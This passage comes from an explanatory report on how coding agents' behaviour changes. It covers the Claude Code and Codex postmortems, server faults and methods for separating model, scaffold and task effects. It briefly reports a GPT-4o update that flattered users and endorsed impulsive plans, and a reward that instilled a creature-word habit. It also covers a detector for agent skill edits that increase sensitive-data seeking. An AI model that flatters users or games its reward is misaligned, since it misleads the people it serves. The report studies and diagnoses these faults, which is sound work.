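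The gradual hiding of thinking text could have provided an even better test of Cherny's claim. Claude Code hid about 25% of the thinking blocks in Vanik's logs on 7 March and about 58% on 8 March, so sessions with hidden text and sessions with visible text probably ran on the same days, on the same projects and for the same user. Fewer reads per edit only in the sessions with hidden text would have been evidence against the claim, as long as the hiding didn't depend on a session's task. However, Vanik's report compares only whole periods.

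### Sessions that never reach the analyst

Missing logs distort a comparison when more are missing from one period than from the other. Vanik lost his detailed logs for January, a month with 7,373 prompts. That left a two-week baseline, too short to show how much reads per edit normally varied from week to week.

Privacy and licensing limit what outsiders can check. Anthropic analyses its users' transcripts with software that protects their identities, so other researchers can't read and relabel the sessions. Tang and colleagues published their labels but withheld quotations from repositories whose licences don't allow reuse. Anyone can recompute their trends from the labels, but they would need the conversations to check whether GPT-5.4 judged sessions from 2025 and 2026 by the same standard.

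Public logs also leave out most work inside companies, and the gaps depend on the agent. Robbes and colleagues found that over 40% of the GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had none in their commits. Some developers turn off the line that credits the agent, and some agents never add one. An update that changes this default would look like a sudden change in the agent's usage. Claude Code had no built-in way to open pull requests on GitHub until 29 September 2025, so a study of pull requests would have missed one of the most widely used agents before that date and recorded a sharp rise afterwards.

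## Developers' reports of changes they traced to a cause

Users can see from their session logs that an agent began to work differently, but not what its provider changed that week. The provider can look up every release and undo one change at a time to see whether the problem goes away. A few companies have published accounts of such investigations. The most detailed one about a coding agent is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026 after weeks of complaints about Claude Code.

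### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software and settings around the model. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork but, according to Anthropic, not the API.

| Change | In effect in 2026 | Models | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| default effort setting lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | those whose users kept the default |
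| bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | those left idle for over an hour |
| prompt instruction limiting the length of text | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | those with the new system prompt |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. After users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, the company made the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on medium effort. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

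The second change was meant to save money and time. Anthropic's servers cache the processed text of a recent session so that they don't have to process it again for the next request. After a long break the text is no longer in the cache, so resuming the session is slow and expensive. Engineers decided to delete old reasoning from a session once, when its user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept deleting it at every later turn, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning.

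This bug changed the record the model received at each step, but not the model itself. In the earlier invented example of an agent fixing how a program reads dates, the agent could still see that it had edited `src/dates.py`, but it might no longer see its reasoning that the month was off by one. It could then read the file again or undo a correct edit. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared.

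The third change was a line in the system prompt telling the agent to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final response, unless the task needed more detail. Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, and Anthropic wanted it to write less. But the company says the extra text makes the model better at hard problems, which may be why limiting it harmed the agent's coding. Anthropic says the line caused the harm in combination with other prompt changes, which it doesn't describe.

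### Why it looked like a single decline

These changes reached different people at different times, so two engineers could have disagreed about whether anything was wrong and when it started. An engineer who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April, when the length limit arrived. One who kept the default effort and returned each morning to the previous day's session would have had a less thorough agent from 4 March to 7 April, and a forgetful one from 26 March until 10 April or whenever the engineer installed the corrected version.

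The idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case, were normal for some people. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

An average over all sessions can hide a fault like this. Suppose 10% of sessions resume after a long break, and the bug lowers the success rate in those sessions from 60% to 40%. The overall rate falls by 2 points, which is far too little for a tracker that runs 50 tasks a day to detect. A test suite that never leaves a session idle for an hour would show no drop, however many tasks it contained.

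### What the internal tests missed

Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first neither its staff's use of Claude Code nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The reasons were different for each change.

In the evaluations, lower effort produced slightly worse results on most tasks and much shorter waits. Anthropic considered this a good trade, but it misjudged how much the worse results would matter to users.

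Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by staff all failed to catch the caching bug. Many employees were running a different build from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug. One, which ran only inside the company, changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public build. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

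Anthropic later gave two models the faulty code to review, along with the related repositories. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is weak evidence that such reviews would prevent future bugs, because the test covered only one known bug and the company doesn't say how many false alarms either model raises on correct code.

Several weeks of internal testing showed no sign of harm from the length limit. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit.

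A 3% drop is hard to detect. If the success rate fell from 60% to 57%, detecting the change with 80% power would take about 4,200 independent runs with the line and as many without it, though fewer if both sets used the same tasks. Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs or a confidence interval, or say how many other evaluations showed no drop, so this one could be a chance result among many. Seeing the same drop in two models makes chance less likely, and deleting one line is easy, so withdrawing it was reasonable even on uncertain evidence. The evidence supports that decision much better than it supports 3% as the size of the drop.

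### Which complaints the three changes explain

| Complaint | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|
| less intelligent work from early March | lower default effort |
| forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | caching bug |
| usage limits running out too fast | probably the caching bug, because changing the record at every turn made the cache useless |
| less thinking and less reading before edits in February | none |
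| hasty work at high effort before 26 March | none |
| similar problems with Claude in other companies' software | none |
| slow responses | none |
| poor results after 20 April | none |

The first three explanations fit well because both the dates and the type of fault match. The decline in Ben Vanik's logs fits less well. It began in February, before the first of the three changes, and his logs end on 1 April, so they overlap with the caching bug for only about a week. Lower effort may have contributed from March, but something else must account for the earlier decline.

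One possible cause is adaptive thinking, which bcherny had suspected in the five bad sessions he examined. Anthropic's report doesn't mention it, perhaps because the company ruled it out or treated it as part of the model's normal behaviour. Turning it off hadn't helped the user whose sessions bcherny examined, but it made a huge difference for at least one other user.

Some complaints came from people who weren't using Claude Code. In the Hacker News discussion where bcherny first replied to Vanik's analysis, one commenter described careless "simplest fix" solutions from Opus 4.6 in GitHub's Copilot. Another said Claude models had become unusable within a month in a different scaffold, which had hardly changed since December. A fault in Claude Code can't explain either experience. But people who comment on a complaint about declining quality are not a representative sample, and bad runs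 are easier to notice after reading that others have had them.

High demand may explain the slowness. Lower effort should have made responses faster, although the lost cache may have slowed some sessions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, quotes a company statement that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. She also quotes a user who found Claude Code barely usable in the days after the last fix.

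Nolan cites two outside measurements, but neither helps settle these questions. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Nolan treats this as a sign of the recent decline, but the three figures are almost equal and compare different models, not the same agent before and after March. The head of another security firm, TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Nobody can check that figure without knowing the tasks, the number of runs and how the team defined quality.

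Anthropic's report is the developer's own account, and it does not include the underlying runs or the number of sessions each change affected. The company's explanation had changed over the preceding weeks. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that Cherny had pointed to adaptive thinking. Two days later, in Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), the company acknowledged only the lower default effort and denied that a shortage of computing power was behind it. By then the caching bug had been fixed for six days. Outsiders can confirm some details, such as the wording of the prompt, but they have to take the company's word for its motives and for the claim that the API was unaffected.

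### Faults in the servers, 2025

Anthropic had published a similar report seven months earlier, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), about faults in the systems that run its models. It gives more figures than the later report and explains one of the faults down to the arithmetic.

The first fault began on 5 August 2025, when 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 started going to servers meant for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how traffic was distributed between servers made this more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

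A low error rate per request can affect many users. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being sent to the wrong server, someone who made 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one bad response. The actual requests were not independent, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. A few people therefore got many bad responses in a row while most got none, so the average rate did not reflect either group's experience.

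The second fault began on 25 August and made some servers produce tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. Engineers identified the faulty configuration and reversed it on 2 September.

The third was much harder to find. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that servers using Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable next token, because different steps of the calculation used different levels of precision. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they corrected the precision problem. This exposed another fault. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on how the server had grouped requests. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

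Anthropic's benchmarks did not show the decline that users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. An agent that writes a syntax error, sees the test fail and corrects it still counts as successful, although the run takes longer and costs more. Comparing error rates or run lengths might have exposed the decline. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations unless a user had submitted them as feedback. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the traffic.

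Anthropic identified the causes in stages. The 9 September entry in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), described two faults, both already resolved, and credited detailed reports from users. Three days later, the company added that one of these faults had also affected Opus 3. The full report on 17 September described three faults.

The evidence for the third fault differs across the three models, so a list of "affected models" would hide how certain each case is. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it relied on complaints consistent with the fault. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

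### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

The other 2025 case concerns a chat model, not an agent, so it provides no evidence about tool use or long runs. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model excessively agreeable. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By 27 April, the company had concluded from feedback and early usage that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect and began restoring the previous version the next day.

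OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the evaluations before release generally looked fine. In an A/B test, which compares groups of users who receive different versions, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured excessive agreement, and OpenAI released the update on the basis of the evaluations and the A/B test.

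The A/B test relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers, and flattery can improve both. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely but would not have shown whether the answers deserved it.

OpenAI is less certain what caused the fault than that it occurred. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards that guide training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the ratings. The rollback is good evidence that the update was responsible, but OpenAI's explanation of which part mattered is a plausible guess.

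OpenAI had better evidence in a later, more harmless case. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. When the researchers later divided the responses by user setting, they found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

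OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same task with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. During training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, so the habit had spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded. Each step compared many outputs with many others, and together the steps provide strong evidence that the reward caused the habit. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI removed the reward, so the company could not yet show a new model without the habit.

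### An investigation that found no main cause

After complaints about its coding agent Codex in autumn 2025, OpenAI assigned a team to investigate full time. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large fault that would explain a lasting decline.

The team moved all OpenAI staff to the same setup as customers, removed more than 60 switches that turned features on or off, and tested every version of the program from 0.40 onwards. They found several smaller problems. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. Accuracy fell when the model repeatedly replaced a long conversation with a summary, a process called compaction, and more sessions were using compaction than before. A bug also made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had connected more tools to the agent over time, so part of the change came from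 how they used it.

OpenAI's search missed at least one fault, according to Fitch, the outside developer who reported it. His *Ghost in the Codex Machine* dates the fault to version 0.43, released on 1 October 2025, which was among the versions OpenAI's team had tested. A security measure changed the environment variables (settings that programs inherit when they start) for commands that the agent ran, and some of those commands then silently switched to a slower way of working. Fitch explains that this happened only in the released version of the program and only on computers set up in certain ways. He reported the fault on 8 January 2026, 14 weeks after the release. OpenAI's finding of no large fault therefore means that its tests did not reveal one, and those tests could easily miss a fault confined to certain computers.

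### Mechanisms and frequencies

A case report can show that a mechanism is possible. The caching bug, for example, shows that an agent can become forgetful without any change to its model, so sessions that resume after a break are worth testing. A report gives strong evidence of a cause when the developer reproduced the fault and removed it with a specific fix. The evidence is weaker when the fault only matches the timing of some complaints, because something else could have caused them.

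Such reports can't show how often these changes happen. A change appears in a report only if somebody notices it and the developer finds a cause and decides to publish. Three published cases could be three of four harmful changes, or three of 300. The reports also omit how many changes developers made without harm.

Generalising from these reports is therefore risky. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* concludes that apparent declines in a model often turn out to be changes in tools or infrastructure. That describes both Anthropic cases, but the GPT-4o update was a change to the model. Software faults may also be easier to trace than side effects of training, which would make them overrepresented among published explanations.

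The cases also can't show how reliable internal evaluations are, because they include only changes that the tests failed to stop. A change stopped before release would not have led to a public incident. Estimating how often tests fail would require a record of every change a developer tested, including the ones it stopped before release, and a way to find harmful changes that nobody complained about.

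## Separating the sources of a change

An agent's model, its scaffold and its users' tasks can all change in the same week. Anthropic could undo each of the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints, but most people who compare runs have less control. The effect of a change in tasks is the easiest to separate, because doing so takes only arithmetic on existing logs.

### How much comes from the task mix

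Suppose a coding agent works on simple and hard tasks, and an analyst counts the runs in which the agent edits a file without reading it first.

| Tasks | Share of runs before | Share of runs after | Edits without reading before | Edits without reading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple | 70% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| hard | 30% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| all | 100% | 100% | 16% | 28% |

The overall rate rises by 12 points. The agent became more careless on hard tasks, but hard tasks also doubled their share of the work, and they always had the higher rate. If $w_t$ and $w'_t$ are the shares of task type $t$ before and after, and $r_t$ and $r'_t$ are the rates, the change splits into two parts:

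$$R'-R=\underbrace{\sum_t (w'_t-w_t)\,\frac{r_t+r'_t}{2}}_{\text{task mix}}+\underbrace{\sum_t \frac{w_t+w'_t}{2}\,(r'_t-r_t)}_{\text{behaviour}}$$

The task mix contributes 0.3 × 35 − 0.3 × 10 = 7.5 points. Behaviour contributes 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 points, all from hard tasks. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this method in 1955 for comparing rates between populations.

Using averages in the formula is a choice. The new behaviour would have raised the rate by 3 points with the old task mix and by 6 with the new one, and 4.5 is halfway between them.

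The two parts always add up to the total, but the second part measures behaviour only if the task types are fine enough. Suppose "hard" covers two kinds of task, with a constant rate of 20% on the easier kind and 60% on the harder kind. If the harder kind grew from a quarter of the hard tasks to half, the rate on hard tasks would rise from 30% to 40% with no change in behaviour. The analyst also has to classify tasks by something fixed before the run, such as the text of the request. Classifying them by the number of steps the agent took would mix behaviour into the definition of difficulty. Every type has to occur in both periods, and the agent's rate on one type must not depend on how many tasks of other types it receives. This last condition could fail if the agent remembers earlier work.

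The logs also need to be large. With 500 independent runs in each period, the 95% interval for the 4.5-point behaviour part is about −0.5 to 9.5, so the true value could be zero. Even a clear result would not identify the cause, because the behaviour part covers everything except the task mix, including the model, scaffold, users' habits and environment.

### Assigning users to versions at random

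The strongest evidence about a new version comes from giving it to a random half of the users. Both groups then bring similar work, so the analyst doesn't have to define task types. Random assignment also prevents keen users from choosing the new version for themselves.

Assigning users to versions is better than assigning sessions, because if one person switched between versions, files and memories left by one would affect the other. The analyst should count people in their assigned group even if they go back to the old version, as in a comparison around a release date. Sessions by the same person are correlated, like repeated runs of one task. If 1,000 users have 20 sessions each and the correlation between a user's sessions is 0.2, the 20,000 sessions carry about as much information as 4,170 independent ones.

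Many companies release software in stages, for example to 5% of users on Monday and 50% on Thursday. A staged rollout is a randomised experiment only if chance decides who gets the new version first. The analyst also has to compare users on the same day. Suppose 1,000 people use the agent each day, and both versions succeed 70% of the time on Monday and 50% on Thursday, when the servers are overloaded. Pooling the two days gives the new version a success rate of 52% and the old one 63%, because most of the new version's users were on Thursday. Comparing the versions within each day correctly shows no difference.

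Random assignment measures the whole effect of a version on its users, including any effect on what they ask for. If the new version handles hard tasks better, people may bring it more of them, and the formula above can then show how much of the difference comes through the task mix. If both groups share servers, a version that needs more computing power can also slow down the other group, which distorts the comparison. If the new version changes both the model and the scaffold, the comparison can't separate their effects.

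### Crossing models with scaffolds

A factorial design separates the effects of components that changed together by testing every combination of old and new versions. A company could randomly assign users to the combinations, but researchers usually run them on a fixed set of tasks, which gives weaker evidence about real use. The table gives invented success rates for an old and a new model in an old and a new scaffold.

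| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 52% |
| New model | 54% | 66% |

Replacing both raises the success rate by 16 points. If the team replaces the model first, the model adds 4 points and the scaffold then adds 12. If it replaces the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 2 and the model adds 14. Both accounts are correct, so there is no single answer to how much the model contributed. They differ because of an interaction, an effect that occurs only when both components are new:

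$$66-54-52+50=10 \text{ points}$$

Averaging over the two orders attributes 9 points to the model and 7 to the scaffold. This averaging is a convention, as it is in the task-mix formula. A team making a particular decision needs only two of the four cells. Going back to the old model in the new scaffold would lose 14 points, while moving to the new model in the old scaffold would gain only 4.

An interaction is harder to measure than an average effect. With 500 independent runs in each cell, the standard error is about 2.2 points for the model's average effect and 4.5 for the interaction, so the 95% interval for the 10-point interaction would be roughly 1 to 19 points. This uncertainty makes it tempting to assume there is no interaction, as the A-B-D adjustment for public archives does.

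Interactions between model and scaffold can be large. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on safety questions, both directly and in three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. One scaffold, called map-reduce, splits a question among several calls to the model and combines the replies. On questions about sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average across models changed by only 0.2 points. Part of the effect came from a change in the questions themselves, because the scaffold usually dropped the multiple-choice options before passing a question on. The study also tested short answers rather than long agent runs.

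Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. The effect of the scaffold differed significantly between models. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder tasks Claude Opus 4.7 gained more from the two structured scaffolds than the weaker Claude models did. The gap between Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds was 14 points when Starace counted every run, and 28 points without the runs affected by a software fault. The fault mostly affected the structured scaffolds, so counting the affected runs as failures understates how well those scaffolds work. Excluding the runs could overstate it if the fault was more common on difficult questions. The simplest scaffold also had a web browser where the other two had a search tool, so the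 tools varied along with the scaffold.

### Shares of the variance

Larger factorial experiments often report how much of the variation in scores goes with each component. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. They write the average score of model $m$ in scaffold $s$ on repeat $r$ as

$$\bar y_{msr}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_s+\gamma_{ms}+\varepsilon_{msr}$$

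where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ the model's effect, $\beta_s$ the scaffold's effect, $\gamma_{ms}$ their interaction and $\varepsilon_{msr}$ the variation between repeats. Each component's share is the sum of its squared values divided by the total. In the invented two-by-two table, the shares are 52% for the model, 32% for the scaffold and 16% for the interaction.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of shares for three open models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Each model-scaffold pair ran once on each task. The table lists these shares alongside those from the other two experiments.

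| Study | Unit of analysis | Model | Scaffold | Model–scaffold interaction | Task or benchmark | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | one run | 2.65% | 0.29% | 0.36% | 31.7% | 65.0% |
| Gringras | one answer | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 15.1% | 77.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | average over many tasks | 58% | 12% | 12% | averaged out | 18% |

Gringras also found that 1.9% of the variance came from interactions between model and benchmark, and 1.5% from interactions between scaffold and benchmark.

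The model accounts for 58% of the variance in the study by Wang and colleagues and under 3% in the others, mainly because Wang and colleagues averaged over tasks before dividing up the variance. When each data point is a single success or failure, most of the variation comes from the difficulty of the task and from chance. In the study by Dan and colleagues, the model accounted for only 2.65% of the variance, even though Kimi K3 solved about 97% of the tasks on average and a weaker model, Inkling, solved about 89%, a difference large enough to matter to users.

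The studies look much more alike if we keep only the model, the scaffold and their interaction, and rescale their shares to total 100%. The model then accounts for 80% in the programming study, 71% in the medical study and about 60% in the safety study, and the scaffold for 9%, 15% and about 20%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the scaffold and its interaction with the model account for about a quarter of the variance. This estimate is probably too high, because the averages for the 25 combinations differ partly by chance and the calculation counts some of those differences as interaction. Repeats account for 18% of the variance, so chance alone would produce an interaction share of about 6% and a scaffold share of more than 1%. Subtracting both leaves about 17%.

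Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that, among leading models of similar ability, the scaffold often affects results on long tasks more than the model does. They cite a leaderboard on which six such models differed by 4.9 points in one scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in that scaffold. They say their claim would be refuted by a factorial experiment on long tasks with comparable models in which changing the model moved scores more than changing the scaffold. Wang and colleagues found that the model had the larger effect in all four of their task areas. However, their models were fairly small and differed a lot in ability, and in one area the scaffold had the larger effect among three of the five models. Their results therefore don't settle the question for leading models.

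Both findings make sense if the shares depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose. Comparing three nearly equal models will always make the scaffold look important. The range of scores also tends to widen as more options are compared. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites an experiment in which five scaffolds spanned 4.9 points and twelve models spanned 16.8. Twelve options would span about 1.4 times as much as five even if the two groups varied equally, so the true difference is smaller than the raw figures suggest, but models still varied more than twice as much as scaffolds.

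The shares also depend on what the researchers measure. Kimi K3's success rate was 96.0% in one of the scaffolds Dan and colleagues tested and 97.5% in another, but it used twice as many tokens per solved task in the second (2.6 million versus 1.3 million). *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three scaffolds with two models and found a 40-fold gap in tokens per solved task, while success rates differed by at most 8 points. Each scaffold also had its own pattern of failures, which recurred with both models. With a crossed design, researchers can therefore attribute a kind of failure to the scaffold even when success rates barely differ.

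Calculation can't always make up for combinations missing from a grid. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains that if a scaffold appears on only one benchmark, its general effect can't be separated from how well it suits that benchmark.

### Removing one component at a time

A full factorial design soon requires too many versions to test. With ten components that can each be on or off, it requires 1,024 versions. An ablation study removes one component at a time from the complete agent, so it requires only 11.

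Wang and colleagues built a small scaffold for this purpose, with switches for planning, summarising old parts of the record and showing all the tools directly, and tested it with two models. On web browser tasks, turning off planning lowered GPT-OSS-120B's average score from 0.18 to zero and its median run length from 176.5 turns to 63. Qwen3.6-35B's score stayed at 0.44, so an ablation with only one of these models would have given a misleading answer about planning in general.

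A component also has to be active during the test. In the five ready-made scaffolds, summarising happened in only 2% to 5% of runs, so removing it could hardly have affected the averages. Wang and colleagues therefore limited the length of the record in their own scaffold to make summaries necessary. Without summaries, Qwen3.6-35B's score on the browser tasks fell by 0.39, because the record exceeded the limit in 67 of 72 runs.

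The effects measured in an ablation study don't sum to the total change when components interact. In the invented two-by-two table, going back to the old model loses 14 points and going back to the old scaffold loses 12, for a sum of 26, but the two changes together gained only 16. Redundant components cause the opposite error. If two lines in a system prompt both tell the agent to run the tests, removing either one may change nothing, and the analyst could wrongly conclude that neither matters when removing both would show an effect. Pairs of components that plausibly affect the same behaviour are therefore worth testing together.

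### Replaying recorded runs

Replay takes the least compute of these methods and gives the weakest evidence about whole runs. The analyst cuts off a recorded run before step $k$ and samples the next action several times from both the old and the new version. Every sample starts from the same history $H_k$, so the analyst is comparing $p_{\text{old}}(G_k\mid H_k)$ with $p_{\text{new}}(G_k\mid H_k)$, the probabilities each version gives to its possible outputs at that step. If only the model differs between the versions, any difference beyond chance is due to the model. The analyst has to resample the old version because it won't always repeat its recorded choice.

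The earlier example of an agent fixing how a program reads dates shows where this fails. In the recorded run, the agent searched the code at step 1 and read `src/dates.py` at step 2. Suppose the new version edits that file at step 2 instead. The next entry in the record is the text returned by reading the file. The record has no result for the edit, so it no longer describes what would have happened from that point on.

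In long runs, the new version's actions quickly diverge from the recorded ones. If it has a 90% chance of matching the recorded action at each step, it has a 35% chance of still matching after 10 steps, 12% after 20 and 0.5% after 50.

One solution is to compare only single steps, but this doesn't show how differences build up. Another is to restore the files and databases to their state at step $k$ and let both versions continue from there with working tools. This shows how the change affects the rest of the run, but it requires saved copies of the environment, and a live website or a customer can't be restored to an earlier state. A third is to have a language model simulate the missing tool results, but its errors could then also cause differences between the versions.

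Even a perfect replay starts from situations the old version got into. If the new version tends to cause a problem at step 5 and handle it badly at step 20, that problem may not appear in any recording of the old version.

### What a release record can narrow down

These experiments need a list of components to test, and records of past releases can supply one. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) studied what coding agents add to a user's prompt, which they call the instruction stack. It consists of the system prompt, other instructions and facts, and tool definitions. They installed every available release of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and OpenCode in a fresh environment, gave each the same short prompt, and intercepted its first request to the main model. They captured this request for 1,886 of 1,911 releases.

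The instructions or tool definitions changed in 544 (29%) of 1,867 transitions between consecutive releases. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 0.6% to 2.0% of the request, depending on the agent. A few were very large. For each agent, 5 to 10 transitions accounted for half of all the characters developers edited.

The changes took several forms:

- Developers mostly added or removed whole passages. Over all the transitions, they added 3,108 segments of text, removed 2,751 and modified 537.
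- Requests grew 7.8-fold in Codex, 4.5-fold in Qwen Code, 2.3-fold in Claude Code and 1.4-fold in Gemini CLI between the first and last release. OpenCode's shrank by almost a quarter.
- Claude Code 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool for finding other tools. The next release restored them a day later.
- Claude Code's rule on comments in code changed five times. An early version banned comments unless the user asked for them, while a later one told the model to match the existing code.

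Someone who noticed more comments in Claude Code's output could check whether that rule changed around the same date. Anthropic published about six releases a week over the period. If 29% of them changed the instructions, an analyst who can date the shift to within a week would have about two such releases to examine. Checking only the system prompt would miss most of the text, since it made up 13% of Claude Code's latest request and tool definitions made up 77%.

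A match in dates still doesn't prove that new instructions caused a change in behavior, because the same release may also have changed how the program shortens tool results or decides when to stop. The study captured only the first request, so it can't detect instructions that an agent loads later. For the four open-source agents, Paixão and colleagues traced the changes to 496 pull requests and separate commits. Only 48% gave a reason for changing the instructions, while another 42% explained only the accompanying code change. Even a stated reason is evidence only of what the developers intended the change to do.

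The next step is to rerun the suspected releases with a fixed model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for 35 successive releases of Qwen Code on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls, but the success rate did not improve significantly. Since the model stayed the same, the scaffold probably caused the increase in usage. With only 50 tasks, however, the study could have missed a real gain of a few points in the success rate.

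They also looked for the parts of the code responsible. Changes to context management and to the code that sends requests to the model most often coincided with worse results. But each release contained many changes, so these correlations don't establish which change was the cause. Testing a suspected change would mean taking two neighbouring releases, moving only that change from one to the other, and running both again.

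### Changes that build up without a release

An agent that saves information about its user can start to behave differently even if nobody releases a new version. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether irrelevant personal memories alter the parameters of tool calls, which are the values an agent fills in when it uses a tool. In one of the paper's 105 scenarios, the agent prepares to merge a large product catalogue. The right setting for checking the data is "comprehensive", but an agent that remembers the user skims novels may choose "quick".

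Each of eight models handled every scenario with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. The request and the tool stayed the same, so only the memories varied. With neutral memories, 5% to 12% of important parameters moved from their no-memory value to a worse one, depending on the model. With trait memories, 38% to 83% did. Neutral memories also add text, so the larger shift with trait memories was caused by their content.

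These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers revised each scenario up to four times to make the effect on GPT-5.2 as large as possible. Some memories also shared words with the tool's settings. When the researchers replaced them with memories of the same trait from other scenarios, the effect was 85% of its original size in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4.

They then scanned 6,062 real tools and flagged 10% as vulnerable. In samples of 50, they could induce the effect in 42 flagged tools and 3 unflagged ones. These figures suggest that roughly one tool in seven is vulnerable, although the estimate depends heavily on the three unflagged cases.

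The experiment added all the memories at once, so it doesn't show how behaviour changes as they accumulate. But even a small share of trait memories had nearly the full effect, so a single new memory might be enough to change behaviour abruptly. An analyst who keeps a copy of the memory with each run can test this by repeating the task with an earlier copy.

Skill files, which contain instructions for a particular kind of work, can also change gradually as people or the agents themselves edit them. Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, score each edit for whether it makes an agent more likely to seek sensitive data. The method has three steps:

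1. Convert the old and new files into text embeddings of length 1, and subtract the old from the new.
2. Scale the difference to length 1, giving $\hat d$.
3. Compute the score $\hat d\cdot w+b$. A regression on labelled examples supplies the direction $w$ and the constant $b$.

The scoring method was tested on 68 pairs of files, predicting each pair with a model fitted to the other 67. It correctly identified whether the edit increased or decreased data-seeking in 62 of the 68 cases (91.2%), and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the labels. Keyword rules were right in 63.2% of cases, and GPT-5.4, when asked directly, was right in all of them. The scoring method has the advantage of being fast and always giving the same score for the same edit.

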